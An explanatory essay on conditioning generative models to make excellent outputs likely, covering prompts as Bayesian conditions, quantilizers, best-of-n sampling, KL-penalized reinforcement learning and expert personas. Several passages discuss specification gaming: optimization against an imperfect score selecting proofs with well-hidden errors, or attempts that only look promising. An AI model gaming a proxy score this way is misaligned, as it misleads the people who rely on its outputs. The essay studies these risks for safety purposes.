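# Conditioning a generative model to make excellent outputs likely

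## The claim that the right condition makes excellence typical

A generative model assigns probabilities to possible outputs and can draw samples from them. Large language models, the most familiar kind, learn from a vast body of writing which token (a word or a piece of one) tends to follow a given passage, and they generate text by sampling one token after another. Conditioning a model means giving it information that changes which outputs are probable. For example, someone can write in the prompt that a text is by an expert, dates from a later year or succeeded at its task.

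Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their designers intend, have argued that a well-chosen condition can make excellent outputs typical. If they are right, nobody needs to search through enormous numbers of poor outputs for a rare good one. That would matter for safety as well as convenience, because a hard search guided by an imperfect measure of quality tends to find outputs that score well for the wrong reasons. However, someone still has to find a condition that works, so the difficulty may have only moved from searching for outputs to searching for conditions.

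### Prompts as conditions

A model's base distribution P(x) is the probability it gives to each text x before anyone applies a condition or selects among samples. Conditioning on information c replaces P(x) with P(x | c) = P(x and c) / P(c), which removes every text that does not fit c and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

An ordinary prompt is the simplest way to condition a model, because it fixes the opening tokens. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes prompting as conditioning on a particular sequence of tokens existing in the world. The sample then shows what would probably come next if that text had appeared in the training data. The paper also counts some fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples or rewards) as conditioning, provided the result is still a conditional version of the original distribution.

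Suppose a mathematician asks a language model to prove an open conjecture. The model cannot copy a proof from its training text, but a referee or a proof-checking program can still tell a correct proof from a flawed one. If the prompt contains only the statement of the conjecture, most of the probability goes to whatever usually follows such a statement in print, such as a survey of partial results, a remark that the problem remains open, or an attempted proof with a gap in it. A correct proof is also possible, because a language model gives every string of tokens a nonzero probability, but the mathematician needs a way to get the model to produce it.

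### Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling

The crude method is best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n outputs, scoring them all and keeping the one with the highest score. It works only as well as the score measures quality. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a technical post on the Alignment Forum, describes how aggressive optimization of a proxy is likely to land outside the region where the proxy is useful, a danger it calls "Extremal Goodhart". If the mathematician's score rewards proofs that look convincing, a large enough n will favour proofs whose errors are very well hidden.

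Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise called a quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper. It ranks outputs by score and samples at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the base distribution, rather than taking the top output. With q = 1 it reproduces the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximizer.

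The attraction is a guarantee about harms that the score leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out the formal version. Let D(a) be the base probability of an output a, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Outputs below the cut-off get probability zero. Those above it get D(a)/q, since the quantilizer has shrunk the field to a fraction q and rescaled. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every output. Now let C(a) be an unknown cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by C(a) and summing over outputs gives

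expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces the work, reports that sampling from the top 10% has an average cost at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and sampling from the top 1% at most 100 times. The designer does not need to know what the cost is, only that the base distribution is acceptable on average. Taylor also proved that no other strategy that multiplies some output's probability by as much as 1/q has a better worst-case guarantee.

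The guarantee depends on the hidden cost being non-negative. If the score also overlooks some great benefits, a base distribution might look fine on average only because those benefits offset hidden disasters, and a quantilizer could keep the disasters while discarding the benefits. Carey shows that the guarantee disappears when the overlooked part of the value has no upper limit. Carey's experiments had mixed results. On three simulated control tasks, quantilizers beat reinforcement learners that had maximized a faulty score, but they clearly outperformed plain imitation of the human demonstrations on only one.

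Best-of-n sampling obeys a similar bound. An output can be selected only if it is among the n draws, so its chance of selection is at most n times its base probability, and the expected cost is at most n times the base cost. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post that expands on Taylor's paper, treats repeated sampling as the obvious way to build a quantilizer. The post proposes using a language model as the base distribution, with a prompt saying that a good person is about to describe how they would accomplish the task.

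### The objection from rare outcomes

The inequality that limits harm limits benefit in the same way. Suppose a single sample has a one in a trillion chance of being a correct proof of the conjecture. A quantilizer that keeps the top 1% raises this only to one in ten billion, even if it scores outputs perfectly. The best of a thousand samples is a correct proof about one time in a billion. For an even chance of seeing one, the mathematician needs about 693 billion samples, and the bound then allows expected harm hundreds of billions of times the base level, so it no longer offers protection.

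Switching to another ordinary base distribution does not help if the proof is about as rare there. The full objection therefore supposes that the proof has odds of one in a trillion under every plausible base distribution, whether of typical mathematicians, careful ones, or mathematicians writing on a good day. Mild selection never finds the proof under any of them, and strong selection gives up the safety that made quantilizers appealing.

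*Quantilizers and Generative Models* reaches the same conclusion without the numbers. A single sample from the "good person" distribution is no more capable than a random good person. Such a model is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both outcomes are improbable under the base distribution. Taking more samples makes the system both more powerful and more dangerous. Each doubling of the number of samples also only halves the fraction of the distribution selected, so training a bigger model for longer probably adds more capability for the same money. A commenter under the post answers that quantilizers were meant for cases where the training distribution is safe and success does not take much filtering. That seems right, but the commenter thereby concedes the point about the proof.

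The one-in-a-trillion figure is an assumption. The true figure depends on the model, the conjecture and how much reasoning the model can do before it answers, and a stronger model may produce the same proof easily. The argument requires only that some valuable results are still this rare for whatever model is used.

### The reply: change the base distribution

The reply is to ask the model for a different kind of document, rather than sample ordinary attempts until a rare excellent one appears. Instead of giving the model only the conjecture, the mathematician might give it the first page of a journal article dated some years in the future and attributed to a leading specialist, with a note that referees have checked the argument and found it correct. Correct proofs would be common among real documents that open this way. If the model's conditional distribution matches that of such documents,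 one sample or a handful will be enough.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* contains a modest version of this claim, in which the prompt changes from a good person to a "good and extremely capable person". This should raise performance from the human average to the top of the human range. It also makes bad outcomes more likely, because any guarantee is now relative to the new distribution rather than the one that people had reason to trust.

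*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, another forum post, goes much further. It proposes using a sufficiently powerful model to simulate a world containing a superhuman alignment researcher, then reading the research. It claims that the training data already contain the information needed to construct such a researcher and that "we just have to extract it". The post also says this approach might be safer than optimization because conditioning favors likely outcomes over optimal ones. A request for a great many paperclips produces someone who buys them from a shop, while a maximizer given the same request might do something far stranger.

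Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model restricted to conditions about the present can only produce what some present-day actor might plausibly produce. If no living mathematician could prove a conjecture, the most likely continuation of any heading that dates the text to the present is a failed proof, however capable the model. This is one reason for proposals to have the model predict research from a later year.

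### Two readings of the reply

Suppose the journal heading works, and a correct proof comes out on the third try. There are two quite different accounts of what happened.

On the pointing reading, the model had the capability all along and the condition only directed the model to use it. The odds of a proof were one in a trillion, on this reading, because the bare prompt led the model to produce the sort of text that rarely contains one. Hubinger and colleagues lean toward this view. They guessed in 2023 that fine-tuning mostly targets existing capabilities rather than introducing entirely new ones, partly because pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, used the vast majority of the computing effort at the time. They add that no condition can elicit a capability that the model lacks.

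On the search reading, finding the heading was itself the optimization. Suppose, for example, that a sampler takes its random choices from a numeric seed and that a proof has odds of one in a trillion. There are about 1.1 trillion seeds that are 40 binary digits long, so roughly one of them should produce the proof. Anyone who supplies that seed gets the proof on the first draw, so the seed looks like a very compact condition. But all the work went into finding it, and trying seeds one after another is best-of-n sampling. Practical prompts fall somewhere between the lucky seed and the plain words "by an expert".

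Work on learning from success gives the search reading some support. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) analyses the common training method of collecting many attempts, picking out those that succeeded and training the model to imitate them. The paper proves that this method exactly solves a constrained optimization problem, even though it appears to sidestep explicit optimization. When the method fails, it hardly changes the model's behaviour. The mathematician should expect this result if none of the collected attempts contains a proof, because the model then has nothing to imitate.

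Evidence could separate the two readings, but a failed prompt is weak evidence. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that a latent capability and an absent one can look identical before any training. They propose measuring how much information a model has to absorb during training. One records the model's error on each new answer before it learns from that answer, then subtracts the final model's average error on fresh examples. The sum of these differences, in bits, is the predictive information that training has written into the model. A small total alongside a large and general improvement would favour the pointing reading. If the model gains a capability only by absorbing a great deal of information from the examples, that capability must have been at least partly missing.

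The size of a condition is a less reliable guide. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortest program that brings a given language model to a given level of performance, counting any prompt, data or added weights as part of the program. Their tasks covered mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, and for some of them 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. For models that had only been pre-trained, however, the programs typically had to reach megabytes or gigabytes before performance levelled off. Post-training, the later stage that turns a model of text into an assistant, cut that length by orders of magnitude.

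151 kilobytes is tiny next to the size of the models, which fits the pointing reading. But it is 1.2 million bits, and 40 bits are enough to single out one item in a trillion. The researchers also count only the finished program, not the procedure that found it. However, they score each program on a whole distribution of problems, which answers the lucky-seed worry because a seed that happens to yield one proof is no help with the next conjecture.

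Whether a heading works on new conjectures is therefore better evidence than how short it is. If someone writes the journal heading in advance, from general knowledge of how mathematics gets published, and it raises the success rate on many conjectures that played no part in choosing it, it is hard to avoid concluding that the heading points the model toward excellent proofs. If each conjecture needs its own heading, which people can find only by checking the proofs that each candidate produces, the headings are working like random seeds.

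Hubinger and colleagues suggest a procedure that would help here, although they offer it for safety and not as a test. They would list conditions in order of decreasing likelihood, measure performance down the list and stop when it no longer improves. If performance stayed flat despite further effort to find new conditions, that would suggest a ceiling set by the model. If it kept improving, but took about as many trials as best-of-n sampling would need for the same gains, that would suggest the gains came from search. For the unwritten proof, the number to compare with 693 billion draws is how many headings the mathematician had to try, counting every proof checked along the way.

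## How much selection a condition performs

Bayes' rule limits what any heading can achieve, however the mathematician found it. Let E be the set of excellent outputs and c a condition. Then

P(E | c) = P(E) × P(c | E) / P(c).

The condition multiplies the chance of excellence by P(c | E) / P(c), which compares how often c holds among excellent outputs with how often it holds in general. Since P(c | E) cannot exceed one,

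P(E | c) ≤ P(E) / P(c).

A condition that holds for one text in a thousand can make excellence at most a thousand times as likely, and it reaches that limit only if every excellent text satisfies it. For excellence to become more likely than not, the probability of the condition, P(c), has to be less than twice the probability of excellence, P(E). So if a correct proof has a probability of one in a trillion, the journal heading can make one more likely than not only if fewer than two texts in a trillion carry that heading. In bits, where each bit is one halving of the possibilities, selecting a correct proof takes 39.9 bits, and the heading has to supply at least 38.9 of them.

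The limit holds only if P(E) and P(c) come from the same distribution. A text that opens with the bare conjecture does not open with the journal heading, so the success rate of one prompt does not limit the success rate of the other. Suppose that one in ten of the documents a model might write about the conjecture opens with the heading, and that half of those contain a correct proof. Proofs then appear in at least 5% of all these documents, even if the bare statement leads to one only once in a trillion attempts. The proof is not rare for this model, and the bare statement is just a bad prompt for it. This reply does not work against the objection from rare outcomes, whose premise is that the proof is rare under every plausible base distribution. If it is also rare in the mixture of all of them, only a very improbable heading can make it typical.

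### An expert author in numbers

Suppose that one author in 1,000 is an expert, that an expert's text is excellent one time in 100, and that anyone else's is excellent one time in a million. The base rate of excellence is

P(E) = 0.001 × 0.01 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 1.1 in 100,000. Conditioning on an expert author raises it to 1 in 100, a gain of about 909 times. The gain falls short of 1,000 because non-experts write about one in eleven of the excellent texts.

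Sampling from the experts takes about 69 texts for an even chance of at least one excellent one, compared with about 63,000 without the condition. Getting an excellent text from the base distribution requires 16.47 bits of selection. The condition supplies 9.83 of these, and the person who reads the texts and picks the best supplies the other 6.64.

The same condition would do little for the unwritten proof. At best, it could raise the odds from one in a trillion to one in a billion, and an even chance would still take 693 million samples. The mathematician could add further conditions, and their bits add up as long as each condition is still rare among the texts that satisfy the earlier ones. Prizewinners are rarer among authors in general than among experts, so "by a prizewinner" contributes less after "by an expert" than it would alone. Even three conditions that each cut the remaining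 texts to a thousandth would raise the odds of the proof only to one in a thousand.

### KL divergence and best-of-n sampling

Researchers usually measure how far a method has moved a model by the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a new distribution Q and a base distribution P, it is

D(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(x) log [Q(x) / P(x)].

This is the average, over samples from Q, of the logarithm of the factor by which their probability has changed. It is measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

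For a condition, Bayes' rule gives that factor as P(c | x) / P(c). Taking logarithms and averaging gives

D(P(· | c) ‖ P) = log [1/P(c)] + Σ P(x | c) log P(c | x) ≤ log [1/P(c)].

The final sum is never positive, because the logarithm of a probability never is. *Parallel repetition*, a paper in theoretical computer science, uses the same steps to prove a lemma about games that players repeat many times in parallel. The two sides are equal when c is an event defined on the output itself. This is a standard fact, which *The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition* (2026) also uses. "The text contains the word theorem" is such an event, since every text that remains after conditioning satisfies it with certainty. At the other extreme, if c is the result of an unrelated coin toss, the two terms cancel and the distribution of texts does not change. Expert authorship falls in between,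 because a text gives only partial evidence about who wrote it.

*A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) derives ordinary conditioning as the smallest change, measured in KL divergence, that gives an event A probability one. The size of that change is log [1/P(A)]. Any method that guarantees a correct proof, whether prompting, sampling or training, must therefore change the model's distribution by at least 39.9 bits.

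Best-of-n sampling moves the distribution somewhat less than a quantilizer of comparable strength. Its KL divergence from the original distribution is at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats. For 1,024 samples this is 5.93 nats, or about 8.6 bits, whereas a quantilizer that keeps the top 1 in 1,024 moves the distribution by exactly 10 bits. The difference arises because there is about a 37% chance that none of the 1,024 samples lands in the top 1 in 1,024, in which case best-of-n returns a lower-ranked output.

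Many papers had treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better output certain, which moves the model by one bit, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so unlikely that the n samples rarely repeat. If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. For a thousand samples from a model that gives no text a probability above one in a billion, the error is at most about 0.002 nats.

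Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of n outputs beats a single fresh sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time. Beating an ordinary output can be weak evidence of excellence. In the expert example, the best of 69 texts by authors of every kind could beat a fresh sample up to 98.6% of the time, yet there is less than one chance in a thousand that it is excellent.

KL divergence can also make a condition look weaker than it is. If experts' texts differed from everyone else's only in how often they were excellent, conditioning on expertise would move the distribution by about 0.08 bits, even though it makes excellence 909 times as likely. The divergence is small because it is an average over expert texts, and 99% of them would still be ordinary. Assessing the risk or benefit of rare outputs requires the largest factor by which any output's probability can grow. That factor is at most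 1/P(c) for a condition c and at most n for best-of-n. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a family of bounds that ranges from KL divergence to this worst-case factor, and the same limit of n follows from it.

### The same factor applied to harm

How far a condition weakens a quantilizer's guarantee follows from the same limit. Suppose someone first conditions on c and then keeps the best fraction q of what remains. Each step can raise an output's probability, first by up to 1/P(c) and then by up to 1/q. So for any hidden cost that is never negative,

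expected cost ≤ 1/(q × P(c)) × expected cost under the original base distribution.

With the expert condition and a quantilizer that keeps the top 1%, the multiplier is 100,000. This is the worst case, in which harms occur only in the best 1% of texts by experts. If experts are more careful than other authors, the actual harm could easily fall. But the guarantee is a thousand times weaker unless there are separate grounds for trusting experts. With such grounds, the multiplier is 100 again, applied to the average harm from experts' texts.

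Capable authors may not be safer. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives the example of a model role-playing an extremely capable biologist who invents something very beneficial that also makes engineered pandemics more likely. The biologist could do this without intending harm. The post describes this as a problem with giving humans more capabilities, not one specific to AI.

Repeated use weakens the guarantee further. If someone requests two texts, both conditioned on an expert author, the probability of a particular pair can rise by a factor of a million. This increase matters a great deal when the harm comes from the combination, as when two harmless-looking files together form working malware, but not when harms add up from one text to the next. MIRI reported a related weakness in Taylor's original proposal, which behaves poorly in repeated games.

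*Anchored Decoding* (2026), a method for reducing the risk that a language model infringes copyright, deals with a similar build-up within a single text. It compares the model with one chosen as safe and sets a budget K for the whole text. At each token, it computes the largest possible log-ratio between the two models' probabilities and limits it to what remains of the budget after the earlier tokens. The tokens' log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the whole text, so no complete text can exceed the budget. A quantilizer gives the same kind of guarantee, with log(1/q) in place of K.

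An ordinary prompt sets no limit on how much selection it performs. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (RyanCarey, 2021) notes that a language model can be modeled as a quantilizer whose q is the likelihood that a human would write the prompt, so any guarantee is very weak. If the prompt is 100 tokens long and each token has a one in eight chance of following the previous ones, q is about one in 10⁹⁰. The guarantee then allows up to 10⁹⁰ times as much harm as the base distribution, which makes it worthless.

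### Improbable conditions that optimize nothing

Most long prompts are improbable mainly because many other things could have been written. A prompt with a probability of 2^-300 therefore does not necessarily perform 300 bits of optimization.

In a town where each day is equally likely to be rainy or sunny, independently of the other days, any particular 100-day weather record has a probability of about one in 10³⁰. The limit from Bayes' rule therefore allows an enormous gain from conditioning a model on such a record, but the actual gain is zero because correct proofs are equally common after every pattern of rain. In the notation above, P(c | E) equals P(c). If the record appears in the text, conditioning on it shifts the distribution over whole texts by 100 bits without changing the distribution over the mathematics that follows.

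Conditioning on a weather record can also perform real selection. Suppose the record includes rain in certain districts on election days, which keeps enough voters at home to elect politicians who favour very strict regulation of AI. Each shower is plausible by itself, and the scenario doesn't require anyone with unusual abilities, but the condition still selects a world with different laws. The record may be no less probable than a random one of the same length, so its probability doesn't show that someone chose it for its effect.

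A better measure is based on how good the result is. *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes measuring the fraction of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* expresses that fraction in bits by taking its negative logarithm. Reaching the second best of eight outcomes scores two bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. A proof attempt that half of all attempts match or beat scores one bit, however improbable its exact wording or the weather report before it. Any argument that predicting human writers provides only a few bits of optimization must also count bits this way.

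So a condition's improbability only sets an upper limit on how much selection it performs. If someone reports that a common phrase made a one-in-a-trillion output typical, either the report is wrong or the output was not that rare. But if someone reports that an extremely improbable prompt produced a proof, we can't tell from the prompt's improbability whether it did a great deal of selecting or hardly any.

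### Information and computation

The work needed to apply a condition is separate from how far the condition moves the probabilities. The most direct way to condition any generative model is rejection sampling, which means drawing an output, discarding it if c does not hold, and trying again. This takes 1/P(c) draws on average for each output kept. In the expert example, each expert text would take about 1,000 drafts, so the 69 expert texts would take about 69,000.

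That is more than the 63,000 drafts needed with no condition, because rejection also discards the excellent texts that non-experts occasionally write. Rejecting on expertise would make sense only if experts were much easier to recognize than excellence. The reader would then have to examine only 69 texts closely instead of 63,000.

A trained language model avoids this extra computation. A prompt that names an expert takes about as much computing as any other prompt of the same length. The developer has already trained the model on vast numbers of passages until its predictions were good, and every later use draws on that training. A comment on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests a similar approach for quantilizers, in which a student model is trained on filtered outputs. If one draft in 1,000 is acceptable, a training set of 10,000 examples would take about ten million drafts, after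 which each new sample would take only one. But if one draft in a trillion is acceptable, a single training example would take a trillion drafts on average.

Training can reduce the selection needed at sampling time only if the model learns to perform the necessary computation. Suppose a prompt gives a very large number, says that it is the product of two primes, and breaks off just before naming them. Nearly all real documents that continue this sentence would give the right factors, so the condition leaves almost nothing to select. But the model still has to factor the number, and if it can't, it will sample from a distribution other than the correct conditional one. The journal heading could fail in the same way if the proof takes more reasoning than the model can manage.

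Writing the prompt may also take work. In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) describes prompt engineering for a model without post-training as finding a sequence of tokens that makes the desired behaviour likely. Korbak calls the search for prompts that satisfy safety constraints a hard combinatorial problem with no clear heuristics to speed it up.

### Reinforcement learning as conditioning

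Reinforcement learning can build a condition into the model. The model generates texts, a reward function r(x) scores them, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. If training maximized only the average reward, the best possible model would produce only the highest-scoring text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and note that it would happen even with a perfect reward function. Researchers have seen milder forms, such as repetitive and less fluent text, in tasks from translation to code generation.

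The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀. Training then looks for the model π that maximizes

(average reward under π) − β × D(π ‖ π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution is

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

with Z chosen to make the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for r(x) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β × D(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same result to simulate reinforcement learning for agents that the user can query but not retrain.

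The solution has the form of Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, and exp(r(x)/β) takes the place of P(c | x), the probability that the condition holds for a given text. Subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward makes this factor a true probability and leaves π* unchanged. The condition c is then an imaginary one that the best texts always satisfy and worse texts satisfy less often, and the earlier limit applies to it.

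Suppose a correct proof earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. If π₀ produces a correct proof with probability one in a trillion, the target π* produces one with probability one half when β is about 0.036. A much smaller β makes a correct proof nearly certain, and a much larger one leaves the model almost unchanged. Hubinger and colleagues describe the same range, from treating the reward as "absolute truth" to updating on it modestly.

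Korbak and colleagues think this view is useful mainly because it separates defining the target distribution from finding a way to sample from it. Reinforcement learning approximates the target by changing the model's weights, while rejection sampling leaves the weights alone and filters outputs. Either method can fail because the target is wrong or because the approximation is poor. For the unwritten proof, a reliable proof checker is enough to define the target, but approximating it is hard. None of the first billion attempts in training would be correct, so there would be nothing to reinforce. Rewarding partial progress might help, but it brings back the risk of rewarding attempts that only look promising.

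Someone who wants a single proof may not mind distribution collapse, provided the model collapses onto a correct one. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge a case for wanting only the best output in tasks such as translation and summarization. But they argue that a full distribution still lets people measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is often poor.

It is less clear how well the inference view describes actual training. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it offers little guidance on practical settings and does not explain why, in one set of experiments, reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Hubinger and colleagues report that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. With the penalties, the model gained more measured reward for the same distance,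 but no more true reward. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-n sampling achieved better trade-offs between quality and KL divergence than penalized reinforcement learning. The Bayesian formula describes where training would end up if it converged perfectly, but these results suggest that real training often stops somewhere else.

### Model error under rare conditions

The limit on P(E | c) assumes exact conditioning of one fixed distribution. A language model that simply continues text meets this assumption for its own probabilities, because the probability of a prompt followed by a continuation is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the continuation given the prompt. But the mathematician needs the model's continuations to resemble those of real documents with the same heading, which is hard to guarantee when the heading is rare.

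Let P now stand for the true distribution of documents and M for the model's version of it. The overall error D(P ‖ M) is at least P(c) times the error on documents that satisfy c. Turning this around,

error under the condition ≤ overall error / P(c).

If the model's error averages one bit per document, its error on expert documents could be as high as 1,000 bits. Under a heading with a probability of two in a trillion, it could be 500 billion bits, enough to get everything in the document wrong. The model may still do well on such documents if it has learned something general about mathematics and journals. But good average performance in training is almost no evidence that it has, because these documents contribute almost nothing to the average. So training has tested the model least on the conditions that could make a very rare output typical.

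If a condition c specifies an exact score on a continuous scale, its probability is zero, so dividing by P(c) is undefined. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* gives the example of an object that could be anywhere on the globe until a measurement shows that it lies on a particular meridian. The chance that it is within 30 degrees of the equator is one third if the instrument's errors are proportional to distance on the ground, and one half if they are proportional to distance on a printed map. A score in a prompt avoids the paradox because someone has to round it, but the rounding partly determines what the condition means.

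Assistants depart further from the assumption. Post-training typically trains a model to respond to prompts but not to predict how likely each prompt is, so there may be no meaningful P(c) to put into the formula. It also changes the distribution that the condition acts on. Bayes' rule then sets no useful limit on how much better one prompt can be than another, so measuring the difference requires trying both on the same problems.

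## Conditioning on an expert author

The simplest way to condition a model on an expert author is to put an expert's byline in the prompt. Language models learn from authors of very different ability, and pre-training does not reward a model for writing better than the author of the passage it is predicting. To predict a beginner's proof well, for example, a model has to predict the beginner's mistakes. The quality of a model's output therefore depends on what the prompt implies about the author, and naming a better author might improve the output.

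### Inferring the author

Let a stand for a kind of author, x for the text so far and y for a possible continuation. Then

P(y | x) = Σ P(a | x) × P(y | x, a),

where the sum runs over all kinds of author. The first factor is the probability that such an author wrote the text so far, and the second is the probability that this author would continue with y. A byline changes the first factor. A language model need not calculate the sum explicitly, but if it predicts text well it has to behave roughly as if it did.

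Hubinger and colleagues also describe conditioning as working back from an observation to the states of the world most likely to have produced it. They doubt that a capable model would represent only the author, because what people write depends so much on their circumstances. They also stress that a prompt supplies only an "observation conditional", a condition on what a data source would show rather than on what is true, so the words "by an expert" establish only that a text is presented as an expert's work.

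That difference can remove most of the benefit of conditioning. In the earlier example, one author in 1,000 was an expert, and knowing that an expert wrote the text made excellence 909 times as likely. Suppose that every expert uses the label "by an expert", and so do 1% of the other authors, some of them novelists and advertisers. Only about 9% of the labelled texts then come from experts, so the label makes excellence about 83 times as likely.

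The text after the byline is also evidence of who wrote it. If the byline makes an expert author ten times as likely as an amateur, but the first paragraph contains an error that amateurs make 100 times as often as experts, the odds become ten to one in favor of an amateur. A language model predicts each token from all the earlier ones, including those it generated, so an early error can lower the quality of everything that follows.

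### Early prompts and buggy code

People soon began to use this idea with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, described GPT-3 as resembling a "superposition of authors" more than any single author. They argued that a good prompt should be inconsistent with continuations the user does not want. To get a translation, they gave GPT-3 a French phrase and wrote that a "masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English".

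The masterful translator prompt worked much better than OpenAI's prompt. The score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, rose from 15.9 to 26.5 on the smaller of two models and from 18.7 to 32.9 on the larger. The translator prompt even beat OpenAI's prompt with ten worked examples, which scored 25.1 and 27.9.

But most of the gain probably came from making it clear that a translation came next, rather than from mastery. Reynolds and McDonell call this locating a task that the model has already learned, which is the same idea as the pointing reading. Under OpenAI's prompt without examples, GPT-3 had often written another French sentence or a row of blanks instead of translating. A bare prompt that put "French:" before the phrase and "English:" after it scored 23.5 and 33.3, slightly better than the masterful translator on the larger model. Reynolds and McDonell tested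 only this one task, for lack of time and money.

GPT-3 can also choose the expert. One prompt was a story about a machine that finds the person most qualified to answer a question, with the person's name left blank. When the question was how humankind should ensure that artificial general intelligence is aligned, GPT-3 filled in Elon Musk. The narrator was surprised, having expected a philosopher or a computer scientist. The person people would name in such a story is not necessarily the one who would give the best answer.

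Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, ran a more careful test on Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public code. They used 158 short programming problems, each with a description and tests. For 30 of these, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one. In the prompt, each new problem followed three of these 30 with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or no examples.

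Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling it to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. Compared with seeing no examples, correct examples improved its code and buggy ones made it worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models still wrote correct code more often than smaller ones after buggy examples, but size helped less than it did after correct examples.

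Author inference predicts this pattern, because programmers who make one mistake tend to make others, and a better predictor picks up that signal more reliably. Another explanation is that strange input confused the model, but Chen and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter much, because public code is full of bugs like the ones they used. The experiment is old and current coding models are far stronger, but tests decided whether the code was correct, so the results don't depend on a reader's impression.

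Not all failures on buggy code happen because the model has inferred a worse author. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports an experiment in which the unfinished program itself contained the bug. With the bug, the share of correct completions fell from 41–55% to 0.5–3%, depending on the model. In one of the two most common failures, the model wrote the same completion as it would have without the bug. Inferring a worse author should have changed the completion, so in these cases the model seems to have missed the bug.

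### The "ARC Technical Report" demonstration

Hubinger and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration with a research question. They used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had fine-tuned with human feedback. They set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to zero, so the model always chose the most probable next token.

Hubinger and colleagues first prompted the model with only a title, "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model generated text stating that there is unfortunately no single solution and that the problem is complex and multifaceted, followed by general advice about defining a system's goals and including ethical considerations. They think this was a sound prediction. A paper published with that title today would probably discuss what a solution might involve without containing one.

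They then put "ARC Technical Report:" in front of the same title. ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. This time the model wrote an introduction that described the alignment problem and included the words "This report presents a full solution to the AI alignment problem". The introduction outlined a report that would survey the challenges, present a comprehensive approach with principles and strategies, and then discuss the implications.

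Hubinger and colleagues say the second output at least seems to be the model's best attempt, but the passage they print announces a solution without giving one. They acknowledge that the label may make a solution more likely, or may only make the claim of a solution more likely. The mathematician's journal heading has the same weakness. A leading specialist's name on the first page will make the abstract more confident, but only checking the proof can show whether the mathematics is better too.

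The evidence is also limited because Hubinger and colleagues printed only their first attempt with each prompt. This rules out cherry-picking but leaves one sample of each kind and no success rate. The model was also fine-tuned, so it no longer simply predicts text, which makes the results harder to interpret. They tried some of the prompts on davinci, an older GPT-3 model without fine-tuning, but at temperature zero it tended to repeat itself or recite memorized passages. It did still seem to predict that no real solution would follow the bare title. The demonstration therefore provides no evidence that the ARC label improves the output of a model that has only been pre-trained.

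### Expert personas in assistants

Advice on using assistants often recommends starting with a line such as "You are an expert in mathematics", which researchers call a persona. Unlike the ARC label, personas have been tested in large experiments, and the results on accuracy are mostly disappointing.

The most favourable of these experiments is in *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The expert persona helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama-3.1-70B did best, improving significantly on 37% of tasks when the persona had a moderately specialized field. Gemma-2-27b got significantly worse on 22% of tasks when the field was very narrow, and improved on half as many.

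*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports that accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. On open-ended tasks, expert personas lowered scores in coding, mathematics and the humanities but raised them in five other categories, including writing and information extraction. With a safety-monitoring persona, a model refused 70.9% of harmful requests on one test, up from 53.2%. The main experiments used small models, with seven or eight billion parameters.

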